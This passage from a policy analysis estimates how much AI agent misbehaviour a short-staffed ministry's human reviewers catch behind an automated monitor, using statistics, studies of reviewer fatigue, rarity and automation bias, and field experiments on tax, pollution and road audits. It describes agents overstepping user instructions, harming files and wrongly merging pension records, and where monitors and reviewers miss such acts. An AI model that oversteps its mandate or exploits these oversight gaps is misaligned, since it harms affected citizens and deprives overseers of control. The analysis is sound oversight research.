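Medical researchers have the same problem when no patient in a trial suffers a certain side effect. They use a shortcut called the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If an event has not occurred in n cases, the upper limit for its rate, at 95 percent confidence, is about 3 ÷ n. This is because, if the true rate is p, the chance of n cases without the event is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 percent when n is about 3 ÷ p.

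The ministry therefore needs about 30,000 clean reviews to show that misbehaviour makes up no more than 1 in 10,000 of the actions the monitor lets through. A team that examines 40 cases a day would take 750 working days, or three years, and would review no flagged actions in that time. At 8 cases a day, it would take 15 years. Accepting less certainty reduces the work only somewhat. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a version of the formula for other confidence levels, and at 80 percent confidence the ministry would still need about 16,000 reviews, or 400 days at 40 a day.

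By then the ministry would probably have replaced both the agents and the monitor, so the result would not apply to the new ones. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also advises checking how thorough the search was before trusting a count of zero. Reviewers who overlook 1 case in 10 would need about 33,000 clean reviews instead of 30,000.

Even after three years of clean reviews, the monitor could still be missing all the misbehaviour. That many clean reviews can't rule out misbehaviour in 1 in 10,000 of the actions the monitor lets through. It lets through about 19,800 actions a day, so that rate would mean about 2 cases a day, which is as many as the ministry's agents commit altogether. To show with 95 percent confidence that the monitor misses no more than a fifth of misbehaviour, the team would need about 150,000 clean reviews.

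Random checks are much better at catching common failures than rare ones. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose that independent auditors question AI researchers about selected pieces of work, to see whether they understand what their AI systems produced. If a quarter of the pieces would fail, 17 audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If 1 in 10,000 would fail, it takes about 46,000 audits to have the same chance. The ministry could use random checks for something that probably goes wrong often, such as whether reviewers write down why they cleared a flag.

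### Has anyone measured a team like this?

No published evaluation appears to have measured how much agent misbehaviour a real review team in a low-capacity state catches. Turan, whose work treats reviewers' attention as a limited budget, uses a simulated reviewer and describes a study with people as future work. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) recruited only eight people, four with an AI auditing tool and four without, to look for errors planted in a research paper written by an AI agent.

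Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest direct test of how well people catch dangerous agent actions. A research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study, and partway through each session it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time, while Anthropic's monitor blocked 89 percent of the same commands. If the ministry's reviewers were only as accurate as the testers, ten of them working full time with a strong monitor would catch about 11 percent of misbehaviour instead of 72 percent. But the testers were approving their own agent's requests while they worked on something else, in a test environment where a mistake had no consequences. A pensions specialist who opens a flag to judge it should do better, although nobody seems to have measured by how much.

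## How workload and skill change the accuracy of each review

So far we have assumed that the hypothetical ministry's reviewers recognise 90 percent of the misbehaviour they examine, however rushed or inexperienced they are. Real people did worse in recent studies of checking AI agents, recognising about 14 to 76 percent, depending on who was checking and what the screen showed them. Studies of patent examiners and radiologists help to explain why.

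### Less time for each case

An examiner at the US Patent Office spends about 19 hours on an average application and must grant the patent unless they can state a reason to refuse it. With each promotion, the office cuts the time allowed per application by roughly 10 to 15 percent. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) followed individual examiners through these promotions, using over a million applications that the office decided between 2002 and 2012. Supervisors assign applications more or less at random, so promoted examiners don't get easier ones. Some pay rises leave the time allowance unchanged, which helps to separate the effect of time from the effect of seniority.

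From the lowest to the highest examiner grade studied, the time per application falls by about half and the share granted rises by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. Examiners with less time search less for earlier inventions and make fewer obviousness rejections, which take the most work. The extra patents also look weaker, because after examiners are promoted, inventors with US patents less often win protection from the European and Japanese offices, which spend more on each application.

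A ministry's reviewer has a similar reason to err towards approval, because only stopping a command requires an explanation. Judging by the patent figures, examiners at first refused about 33 percent of applications, and between 14 and 23 percent when they had half the time. If every extra approval was a mistake, and the ministry's reviewers reacted the same way, halving their time would cut their accuracy from 90 percent to between 38 and 63 percent. This is a crude conversion from 19-hour cases to 15-minute ones, but it gives some idea of the scale.

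Working faster also lets reviewers examine more flags. Two full-time reviewers get through 40 cases a day at 15 minutes each, or 80 at seven and a half minutes. With the strong monitor and ranked flags, the faster pace raises the share of misbehaviour that reaches a reviewer from about 61 to 70 percent. If accuracy is 90 percent at the slower pace, it must stay above 61 × 90 ÷ 70, or about 79 percent, for reviewers to catch more misbehaviour overall at the faster one.

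| Monitor and order | Cases a day | Misbehaviour that reaches a reviewer | Accuracy needed for the faster pace to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, ranked | 40 → 80 | 61% → 70% | 79% |
| Strong, ranked | 8 → 16 | 42% → 50% | 75% |
| Weak, ranked | 40 → 80 | 19% → 26% | 66% |
| Strong, no order | 40 → 80 | 16% → 32% | 45% |

Hurrying helps least when flags are ranked well, because the first 40 cases already contain most of what the reviewers could find. At an accuracy of 38 to 63 percent, hurrying would be a mistake in all three ranked rows, but it would probably help with unordered flags, where each extra case is as likely to be real as the last.

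With ranked flags and a strong monitor, increasing review time from 15 to 30 minutes a case is also worthwhile if it raises the share of misbehaviour that reviewers recognise from 57 percent to more than about 66 percent.

### Long runs of false alarms

Turan models how a long queue affects a single reviewer's accuracy. The test set has 125 actions by coding agents, most of them ambiguous or disguised. Turan labelled 42 of them as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as needing to be blocked. A monitor scores each action, and those above a threshold go to a simulated reviewer, who judges the first 10, 25 or 50 perfectly. After that, the reviewer's reliability drops by 2 percentage points with each further action, to a floor of 20 percent. A dangerous action gets through if the monitor doesn't escalate it or the reviewer misses it.

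| Reviews before fatigue begins | Dangerous actions that get through if the monitor escalates everything | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 64% | 56% |
| 25 | 57% | 64% | 42% |
| 50 | 39% | 72% | 22% |

In each case the reviewer does better with fewer actions to judge, because routine actions no longer use up attention needed for dangerous ones. But Turan used no human reviewers and assumed the fatigue curve, and a reviewer who tires this quickly will nearly always do better with a shorter queue. The percentages also don't apply to the ministry, where 1 in 10,000 actions is dangerous, compared with two thirds of Turan's.

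The result also depends on the order of review. If Turan's reviewer took the highest-scoring actions first, extra low-scoring actions would come at the end of the queue. They couldn't tire the reviewer before the important cases, and the reviewer would still catch at least a fifth of any dangerous ones, so escalating more would never do harm in this version of the model. A long list is therefore less risky for a ministry that ranks its flags, provided that the reviewers can stop when they are tired.

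Turan also had an AI model label the actions in the role of three different reviewers. Their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 actions safe and the "cautious" one 45. Simulated labellers are weak evidence about people, but reviewers in a real ministry could also disagree. Everyone would agree that a widow should keep both her pensions, once they knew about them, but they might disagree about whether an agent may install a new software package without asking. In such cases, a reviewer's accuracy depends on whose answer counts as correct.

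Security teams have dealt with false alarms for decades. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that analysts face thousands of alerts a day and that 71 percent of professionals in security operations centres experience burnout. Burnout could easily make reviewers leave sooner, and retention is already a problem for the ministry, though the burnout figure does not measure accuracy.

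It is less clear that false alarms make analysts worse at recognising real attacks. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) compared people who classified simulated alarms when 50 percent were false with others who did so when 86 percent were. An earlier paper, *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (Roden, Layman and colleagues, 2019), suggests that analysts grow comfortable with high false-alarm rates because seeing a lot of normal activity makes abnormal activity stand out. That view rests partly on personal experience. Also, one alarm in seven was real even at the experiment's higher false-alarm rate, whereas only one in 126 of the ministry's unordered flags is real.

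Some people deal with the burden of review by ending it altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collects 290 reports of agents harming users' files, and weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. The reports include only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how risky the setting is on average. But they show a failure that a gradual fatigue curve leaves out, in which a single change of setting reduces accuracy to zero. In interviews and a survey, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners also adjust how closely they watch an agent according to how much time they have and how tired they are.

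Reviewing flags may tire the ministry's part-time reviewers less than full-time ones. Two people who each examine four flags a day are unlikely to get tired from reviewing, though they may already be tired from their other work.

### When real cases are rare

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which searchers missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one and 30 percent when 1 in 100 did.

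Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether experts also miss more targets in their ordinary work when targets are rare. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. With these included, about 1 percent of cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 images in one sitting, knowing it was a study, and missed 12 percent. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work, so at least those seven were not too faint to see.

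The two settings differed in more than rarity, because one was real work and the other was an experiment. But real patients should have made the radiologists more careful, not less, so rarity still seems the best explanation.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a review of 29 publications, shows that people need more evidence before they report a target when targets are rare, but do not become reliably worse at telling targets from harmless items. Professionals showed the effect about as much as novices, and time limits made no reliable difference to it. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which may mean that journals favoured striking results, so the true effect could be somewhat smaller than the published average.

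The same review found a larger effect when people learned after every decision whether they had been right. People who are repeatedly told that a case was harmless presumably come to expect the next one to be harmless too. Ministry reviewers would seldom get immediate feedback, so laboratory results may overstate how much accuracy they lose.

Attention also affects accuracy. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of images, and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering.

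Ranking the flags makes real cases less rare for the people who read them. With the strong monitor:

| Cases a day | Share of reviewed cases that are real |
|---|---|
| 40, no order | 0.8% |
| 200, ranked | 0.8% |
| 40, ranked | 3% |
| 8, ranked | 10% |

The smallest team therefore works in the least discouraging conditions. If the 40-case team missed 30 percent of real cases, as the radiologists did, it would catch 43 percent of all misbehaviour instead of 55 percent. Reading a command log differs from searching an image, and nobody appears to have repeated the radiologist experiment with people who review agents' actions.

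### Deferring to the machine

A reviewer sees the monitor's flag, which is a sign that something is wrong, alongside the agent's explanation, which usually makes the action sound sensible. After a hundred false alarms, the reviewer has good reason to believe the explanation.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports this happening in three studies of 12 people each, who checked the work of a web-browsing agent. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. Displays that emphasised the overall process made this worse. The merge of 312 pairs of pension records also follows a reasonable process, since a careful clerk would also find duplicates and keep the newest record. The mistake about the widows is visible only in the individual records.

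People also defer to automatic tests. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. Participants readily noticed defects in the agent's solutions when the visible checks failed. They fixed only 28 of the 71 defects that the checks did not catch, although the instructions had told them that the checks covered only basic functions. They had rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 79 percent of the defects they missed.

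People don't necessarily judge an agent's actions more critically when software has filtered out harmless ones. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group judged every action and blocked 60 percent of those seven. Another group judged only the ten actions an AI model had escalated, which included all seven, and blocked 54 percent of the seven. These figures probably understate how often people's decisions matched their wishes, because some may have been happy for the agent to buy unrequested $12 travel insurance.

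Reviewers can err by dismissing a machine's correct advice as well as by deferring to its mistakes. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers of mammograms missed 45 cancers in 1,760 readings. The first reader had also missed 32 of these, perhaps because they were hard to see. In the other 13, AI had correctly marked the cancer and the second reader dismissed the mark. A ministry that warns its reviewers against trusting software too much could end up with more errors of this kind, because reviewers might dismiss the monitor's correct flags.

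### How much expertise is worth

Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded how well participants knew Python, the language used in the tasks. The six beginners fixed 17 percent of the hidden defects, the 23 intermediate programmers fixed 39 percent, and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If these results hold more widely, a ministry should choose reviewers for their knowledge of the underlying work rather than their experience with AI tools.

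Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of that gap is the time they took to repair the defect, so it doesn't prove that five more minutes would have helped them find the defects they missed.

The groups are small, but if the percentages are roughly right, expertise can matter more than headcount. With the same strong monitor and ranked flags, one full-time reviewer as accurate as the advanced programmers examines 20 cases a day and catches about 30 percent of all misbehaviour. Ten full-time reviewers as accurate as the beginners examine 200 cases a day and catch about 13 percent. Both percentages may be too low for flagged actions, because a reviewer who sees a flag knows that something might be wrong, while these participants had no such warning.

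This is a problem for a country such as Egypt, which has many junior specialists and few senior ones. It also complicates the idea of filling empty posts with recent graduates. The study measured only programming skill, not knowledge of a field such as pensions.

Experts are more accurate on average, but they have the same weaknesses as less skilled reviewers. The radiologists who missed 30 percent of cancers had between 5 and 30 years of experience.

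### Does human review give false assurance?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that such policies can do harm. People are poor at overseeing algorithms, so requiring oversight makes a flawed algorithm look safe without removing the danger. An agency can then adopt the algorithm and avoid responsibility for the results.

The studies above give a good deal of support to the first half of the argument, about people's ability. The last column below shows what the ministry would catch with the strong monitor, 40 ranked cases a day, and reviewers as accurate as each group.

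| Group | Share of real cases recognised | Ministry's catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, when 1% of cases are real | 70% | 43% |
| Lay people asked about every agent action | 60% | 36% |
| Advanced programmers, hidden defects | 57% | 35% |
| Beginner programmers, hidden defects | 17% | 10% |
| Anthropic's testers, dangerous commands | 14% | 8% |

Yan's participants also had a false sense of security. They reported high control under all three arrangements tested, including one in which they set standing rules for the agent and then blocked only 40 percent of its overreach. They had mostly chosen the rule "ask me", and when the agent asked, they approved two thirds of the actions that nobody had requested. A minister whose reviewers reported the same confidence would have no reason to doubt them.

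The assurance that review provides can do more harm than the review does good if it leads the ministry to run many more agents. Without review, two harmful acts a day go through. Reviewing 40 ranked cases with 90 percent accuracy reduces that to 0.9. But if the ministry feels safe enough to run nearly twice as many agents with the same two reviewers, about two a day go through again. At 57 percent accuracy, running one and a half times as many agents is enough to cancel the benefit. None of these studies measures how much faster agencies adopt AI because a person reviews it, and a government in a hurry might adopt agents without any reviewers.

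One reply to Green is that better design can repair review. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four displays:

| Display | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
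| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| With the exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| With the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

People clearly did better when they were given the relevant facts. Organising the facts seemed to help further, but the study was too small to be sure. It did not help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps: people approved 7 of 30 of these whether or not the facts were organised. Half of the requests were harmful, so the study did not test how well people review when harmful requests are rare.

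Whether a better display suits the ministry also depends on how it orders its flags. The organised display took twice as long to review as the short description but raised the share of harmful requests refused from 45 to 76 percent. If the ministry's reviewers faced the same trade-off, they could review 80 cases a day with the short description or 40 with the organised display. Switching to the organised display would raise the catch rate from 31 to 46 percent with ranked flags and the strong monitor, but lower it from 14 to 12 percent with unordered flags.

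Other design changes have helped less. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't improve meaningfully, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Naito notes that explanations have often failed to reduce people's bias towards trusting automation. A display that makes reviewers feel better informed without making them more accurate would confirm Green's worry.

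Some evidence suggests that training helps too. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three tasks, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent. Practice may explain part of the rise, because no comparison group went without the results. For rare targets, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, such as pairing searchers and forcing them to slow down. Only mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also raised false alarms. In breast screening, inserting test cases did no better than having two people read each image, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. A ministry short of reviewers can't supply a second reader, and if its staff stay two years on average, it will have to keep repeating its training.

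These replies weaken the claim that human review can't work, since the right information can cut mistakes by about half, but they don't address Green's point about flawed systems. An agent that accurately applies an unfair eligibility rule is doing what its operator authorised. A reviewer looking for misbehaviour would therefore be correct to clear all its actions, and the ministry could still tell the people it turned away that a human had checked their case.

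## What field experiments show about inspection with few inspectors

Nobody seems to have measured how much AI agent misbehaviour a short-staffed ministry catches, but economists have studied other kinds of inspection in Senegal, Pakistan, India and Indonesia, which have too few inspectors. They looked at who should choose the cases, how many inspectors there should be, and what happens when an inspection becomes certain. These inspectors checked taxpayers, factory owners and village officials, so some results apply to AI agents much better than others.

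### Who should choose the cases

Until 2018, tax inspectors in Senegal decided which firms to audit. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which inspectors chose half of the annual audits and a risk-scoring algorithm chose the other half. Inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the algorithm's audits than their own. The algorithm's audits also detected 47 percent less evasion, were less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

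*How to Target Enforcement at Scale* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper on the experiment, explains how the score worked. The researchers merged firms' tax returns with customs records, government payments and some reports from trading partners. A firm got points for discrepancies, such as declaring less turnover than its imports and state contracts implied. It got fewer points for anomalies, such as a much lower profit margin than similar firms. The algorithm added up the points over four years and picked the highest-scoring firms in each tax office. The researchers set the weights by judgement, partly because Senegal had few digital records of past audits to learn from.

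The algorithm had outside information on only about 28 percent of taxpayers. In the preliminary results, its audits were more likely than the inspectors' to uncover evasion at firms with such information, but less likely at other firms. The inspectors could also draw on what they knew about the firms, and tended to specialise by industry or district. EDI (2018), the research programme behind the experiment, counted 52 inspectors across the seven main tax centres in the first year.

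The estimates have changed a good deal between versions. The preliminary results from 2022 showed about the same evasion per completed audit under both methods. In an interim abstract, Brockmeyer still described the amounts as similar and added that the algorithm's audits were faster and needed less manpower. Another version of *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, from the Centre for Economic Policy Research, gives 18 points and 89 percent instead of 17 points and 47 percent. Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats*, record that World Bank analysts reran the code behind the current figures and reproduced them. This makes an arithmetic error unlikely, but the size of the gap evidently depends on choices in the analysis. In all versions, inspectors carried out fewer of the algorithm's audits.

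The hypothetical ministry still has reason to rank its flags. The Senegalese algorithm did worse than experts who already knew many of the firms, whereas a reviewer who opens flags in the order they arrive uses no knowledge to choose them. To choose well without a score, the ministry's reviewers would need to know something about the 202 flagged actions before opening any of them. A pensions specialist might pick out bulk merges from a list of titles, but would have little basis for choosing between 50 changes of address.

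### Audits that nobody carries out

The Senegalese inspectors could tell which cases they had not chosen, because their spreadsheets marked those cases as "New methods". The head of the tax administration urged them to alternate between these and their own cases but could not enforce this, and the law ruled out changing their financial incentives. By the end of the year, the inspectors had carried out only part of the 2019 programme, which listed 1,298 firms.

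The inspectors were reluctant to start the algorithm's cases partly because they preferred large firms. The firms they chose reported revenues 50 to 80 percent higher than those the algorithm chose. But even among firms of equal size, they were less likely to start the algorithm's cases than their own. The gap was wider for full audits, which require a team to visit the firm and can last for months, than for desk audits, which one inspector does from the office. The inspectors may have expected to find less in the algorithm's cases, or disliked having a computer choose their work.

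For a random sample of desk audits, the researchers also gave inspectors either a readable file of the firm's data or a list of its main risk flags. Inspectors were more likely to start these audits, but they did not find significantly more evasion.

Audits that inspectors don't complete can account for a large part of a shortfall in detection. If inspectors completed 70 percent of their own cases (an invented figure) and 53 percent of the algorithm's, the algorithm's cases would yield 24 percent less per planned audit than the inspectors' own, even if every completed audit found the same amount.

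The same thing could happen with flags. If the ministry's reviewers left a random 17 percent of their 40 ranked cases unopened, the catch rate would fall from 55 to 46 percent. They would more likely skip the long cases, such as the merge of 312 pairs of pension records, and those may well be more dangerous. In either case, a ministry that counts assigned flags rather than completed reviews would report full coverage.

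### Where algorithms did better

Another experiment in Senegal had the opposite result. The tax administration was compiling its first digital property register in Dakar, the capital, and had to estimate what each building would rent for. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus Algorithms*, randomly divided 94 neighbourhoods with over 41,600 properties into two groups. Field staff valued the properties in one group by their own judgement, while an algorithm valued those in the other from satellite images and features the staff recorded. The researchers also tested a version of the algorithm that used only remotely collected data. They compared all three methods with certified assessors' valuations of 2,289 properties.

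The algorithm that used staff records reduced the average error by 45 percent, and the one that didn't use them reduced it by 56 percent. The second did better because staff had recorded some features incorrectly.

The staff's errors came mainly from not knowing what buildings were worth. They undervalued expensive properties in the field, and they did the same in a test using photographs, where nobody could bribe them. They also valued the same building 31 percent lower when the researchers described its owner as retired. Neither training nor experience would have helped much. Staff kept an advantage only for the cheapest properties, which they were less likely to overvalue.

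Knebelmann and colleagues attribute the contrast with the tax audits partly to the audit inspectors' high level of skill. The other difference is that the property algorithm learned from 4,916 valuations by professional assessors, while the audit algorithm had no reliable record of which firms were evading tax.

The ministry would struggle to collect a comparable set of correct answers. Every building has a value, so the algorithm could learn from each valuation. But experts who judged 4,916 randomly chosen agent actions would probably find no misbehaviour. If they judged 4,916 flagged actions instead, they would see about 39 real cases. At 15 minutes per action, that would take about 1,230 hours, or more than two years for two reviewers with an hour a day.

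Tax authorities can learn a lot from random audits because evasion is common. In some years, Pakistan assigned its income tax audits entirely at random. Lacoste and Farooq (2025), in *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning*, used those years to estimate how much auditing each taxpayer recovers at once, how it changes the tax they pay later, and what it costs. They applied their targeting rule to years in which officials had chosen some or all of the cases. The actual programme lost almost 173,000 rupees (about $1,700) per audit, while the rule would have gained an expected 285,000 rupees (about $2,800).

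Choosing taxpayers to audit by how much the audit would recover immediately did worse than choosing them by how it would affect what they paid later. This suggests that the ministry may sometimes do better to review a small error before a flag with more harm at stake, if understanding the error would let it correct an instruction that causes hundreds more.

The Pakistani rule is a calculation from past returns that no tax office has yet used. It does not account for inspectors failing to carry out the audits it recommends, which the experience in Senegal shows can happen. Bachas and colleagues estimate that machine learning would have raised detected evasion only moderately in Senegal, so the Pakistani gain may depend on having years of random audits to learn from.

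### Adding inspections

The Indian state of Gujarat has strict pollution limits and too few qualified inspectors to enforce them. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at a random group of factories. According to a summary of the same name by J-PAL, a research network that runs field experiments, 481 of 960 highly polluting plants got the extra inspections. Each of the 481 was due one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 percent chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year. The regulator could not choose which of these plants got the additional visits.

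Doubling the number of inspections improved compliance only slightly. The extra visits were assigned at random, and they found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose. When the regulator used its own judgement, it inspected half of the plants less than once a year, but could visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an inspection targeted by the regulator reduces pollution three times as much as a random one. They derived this estimate from a model fitted to the experiment, because they did not run a trial in which the regulator chose where the extra inspections went. They also found that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted, so better measurements would have further improved its choices.

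The ministry would face a milder version of this problem if it hired more reviewers and gave them flags at random. Suppose it already examines the 40 most suspicious flags a day and doubles its capacity. Examining 40 of the remaining flags at random would raise the catch rate from 55 to about 59 percent, while examining the next 40 on the ranked list would raise it to 63 percent.

Indonesia got far better results from extra staff. In the mid-2000s it moved the largest few hundred corporate taxpayers in each region into separate offices with four to five times as many staff per company. Basri, Felix and colleagues found in *Tax Administration versus Tax Rates* (2021) that these firms' tax payments rose by 127 percent over the following six years. The added administration cost about 1.5 percent of the added revenue.

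| | Special offices | Ordinary offices |
|---|---|---|
| Companies for each account officer and each auditor | 17 to 26 | 56 to 125 |
| Average experience of account officers in 2008 | 8.3 years | 7.9 years |
| Individual taxpayers to handle as well | None | Hundreds or thousands |

Staff in both kinds of office were about equally experienced, so the increase probably came from giving each firm more attention. Account officers with fewer firms can build detailed profiles, ask more questions and visit more often. They can also answer firms' questions, and firms in one survey were somewhat more satisfied with the special offices. Part of the increase may therefore come from better service.

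Indonesia did not assign the firms at random, and nobody kept the spreadsheets it used to choose them. Basri and colleagues compared each group of transferred firms with similar firms in the same region that stayed in ordinary offices. The transferred firms and the comparison firms had followed very similar trends before the change, so the comparison is fairly convincing, but something else about the chosen firms could still explain part of the gap. The reform covered only about 4 percent of firms, those with the most tax to pay. For comparison, Basri and colleagues cite a Brazilian programme that lent towns money to modernise their tax offices and brought in only about as much as it cost.

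Extra staff achieved much more in Indonesia than extra inspections did in Gujarat. One likely reason is that Indonesia concentrated its staff on the firms that mattered most and let them decide what to look into, whereas Gujarat's additional inspectors went to sites chosen by lottery. But the two studies measured different things, and firms may find it easier to declare more income than to install equipment that cuts pollution.

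Even in Indonesia, the returns diminished. Four to five times the staff per firm brought in 2.3 times the tax, so each member of staff collected about half as much as before. The decline is steeper for the ministry's ranked flags, where reviewing 40 cases a day instead of 8 takes five times the hours and raises catches by about half.

The lower return per person hardly mattered to the tax office, because the extra revenue was 64 times the extra cost. The ministry of social affairs will have a harder time making the case for new reviewer posts, because the pensions that a reviewer saves don't show up in the finance ministry's accounts the way extra tax revenue does.

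### Making an audit certain

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money, typically about $8,800 each. Normally a village had about a 4 percent chance of an audit. Before construction began, Olken's survey staff told 283 of the villages that the government's auditors would definitely come, and the audit agency confirmed this by letter about two months later.

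To find out how much money went missing, engineers dug up samples of each finished road and estimated what the materials and labour had cost. They also built four short test roads to see how much sand and gravel is lost without any theft. On average, 24 percent of reported spending was missing. The promise of an audit cut the missing share from roughly 28 to 20 percent.

The audits seem to have been worth the money. J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia* puts the cost at $500 per audit and the net benefit to the village at $245. The audits had the greatest effect where officials would soon face an election.

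Almost a fifth of the money still went missing where an audit was certain. The auditors mostly found procedural faults, which were seldom good enough evidence to prove a crime. Project officials also gave more jobs to their relatives, which an audit of receipts and gravel is less likely to catch. A reviewer could make the auditors' mistake by checking that somebody had authorised the merge of pension records but not whether the widows' records were duplicates.

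Olken also tried to involve villagers by sending out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money and, in some villages, anonymous comment forms. On average this made little difference. But *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020) reanalysed the data and found that involving villagers substantially reduced missing spending in villages without an audit. The effect disappeared where an audit was also due, perhaps because villagers left the job to the auditors. District clerks who notice odd changes to pension records might likewise stop reporting them if they believe ministry experts check everything.

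### Penalties

The engineers in the road experiment took their measurements before the final round of audits, when auditors had visited only one village in each of the chosen subdistricts, or roughly a quarter of the villages that expected them. So most of these villages had stolen less because they expected an audit, not because they had been through one.

An AI agent may not respond to such a promise. It has no salary, reputation or election to lose, and an agent that misreads its instructions makes the same mistake whether or not anyone will check. Much of the measured benefit of inspection in these countries came from people changing their behaviour:

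| Study | What changed | Main result | Where the result came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senegal, tax audits | Who chose the cases | 47% less evasion detected with the algorithm | Detection |
| Dakar, property tax | Who set the values | Errors 45% to 56% smaller with algorithms | Accuracy of each judgement |
| Pakistan, tax audits | Who to audit, in a simulation | A gain per audit instead of a loss | Money recovered and later behaviour |
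| Gujarat, pollution | Twice the inspections, assigned at random | Slightly better compliance | Behaviour |
| Indonesia, tax offices | Four to five times the staff per firm | Taxes paid up 127% | Mostly behaviour |
| Indonesia, village roads | Chance of an audit, from 4% to 100% | Missing spending down 8 points | Behaviour |

The two Senegalese studies are therefore the best guide to what reviewers of agents can achieve, because neither result depends on fear of being caught. The Indonesian results are the most encouraging in the table but the least likely to carry over. The ministry's two part-time reviewers examine about 4 percent of flags, the same as the normal chance of an audit in Java. Promising to audit every project in Java would have done some good before any auditor arrived, whereas the ministry would gain nothing from promising to review every flag until its reviewers had opened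 them.

Penalties can still influence the people around an agent. A contractor that expects the ministry to check its agents and withhold payment for bad work has a reason to test them first. Employees who write careless instructions may also take more care.

Unlike a tax office dealing with a firm, the ministry can also edit the agent it reviews. Auditing one firm might frighten its neighbours, but correcting a faulty instruction changes every copy of the agent that uses it. One good review could therefore be more useful than one good audit, provided that somebody can trace the fault and the supplier allows the change. But if the ministry corrects only the faults its reviewers notice, the remaining faults will increasingly be the kind they overlook. This resembles the hiring of relatives in Java, although no agent is trying to hide anything.

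### Records

In Senegal, the audit algorithm did better where it had outside data. If that pattern holds for AI agents, a monitor should have an advantage over the audit algorithm, because an agent's log can record every command, while tax evaders keep business off the books.

But a complete log doesn't show whether the agent should have done what it did. To catch the error about the widows, the monitor would need to compare the log with the rules for survivors' pensions, much as the Senegalese score compared tax returns with customs records. Such comparisons take work when an administration's records are scattered. The files behind the Senegalese study include dozens of spreadsheets from different offices and years.

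Misbehaviour is also much rarer than tax evasion. Bachas and colleagues cite estimates that Senegal fails to collect 23 percent of the value added tax it is owed and close to 63 percent of income taxes. An inspector there who picks a firm at random has a fair chance of finding unpaid tax, while a reviewer who picks one of the ministry's 20,000 daily actions at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding misbehaviour. Good targeting therefore gives the ministry a far larger advantage than the threefold one estimated for Gujarat. With the strong monitor, examining the 8 most suspicious actions a day catches about a thousand times as much misbehaviour as examining 8 at random.

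### Familiarity

Reviewers of AI agents might do worse at choosing cases than the Senegalese tax inspectors did, even if they are equally capable. An inspector in Dakar may have followed the same industry for years, and firms change slowly, while a reviewer may have worked with an agent for a few months, and a software update can change how it behaves overnight.

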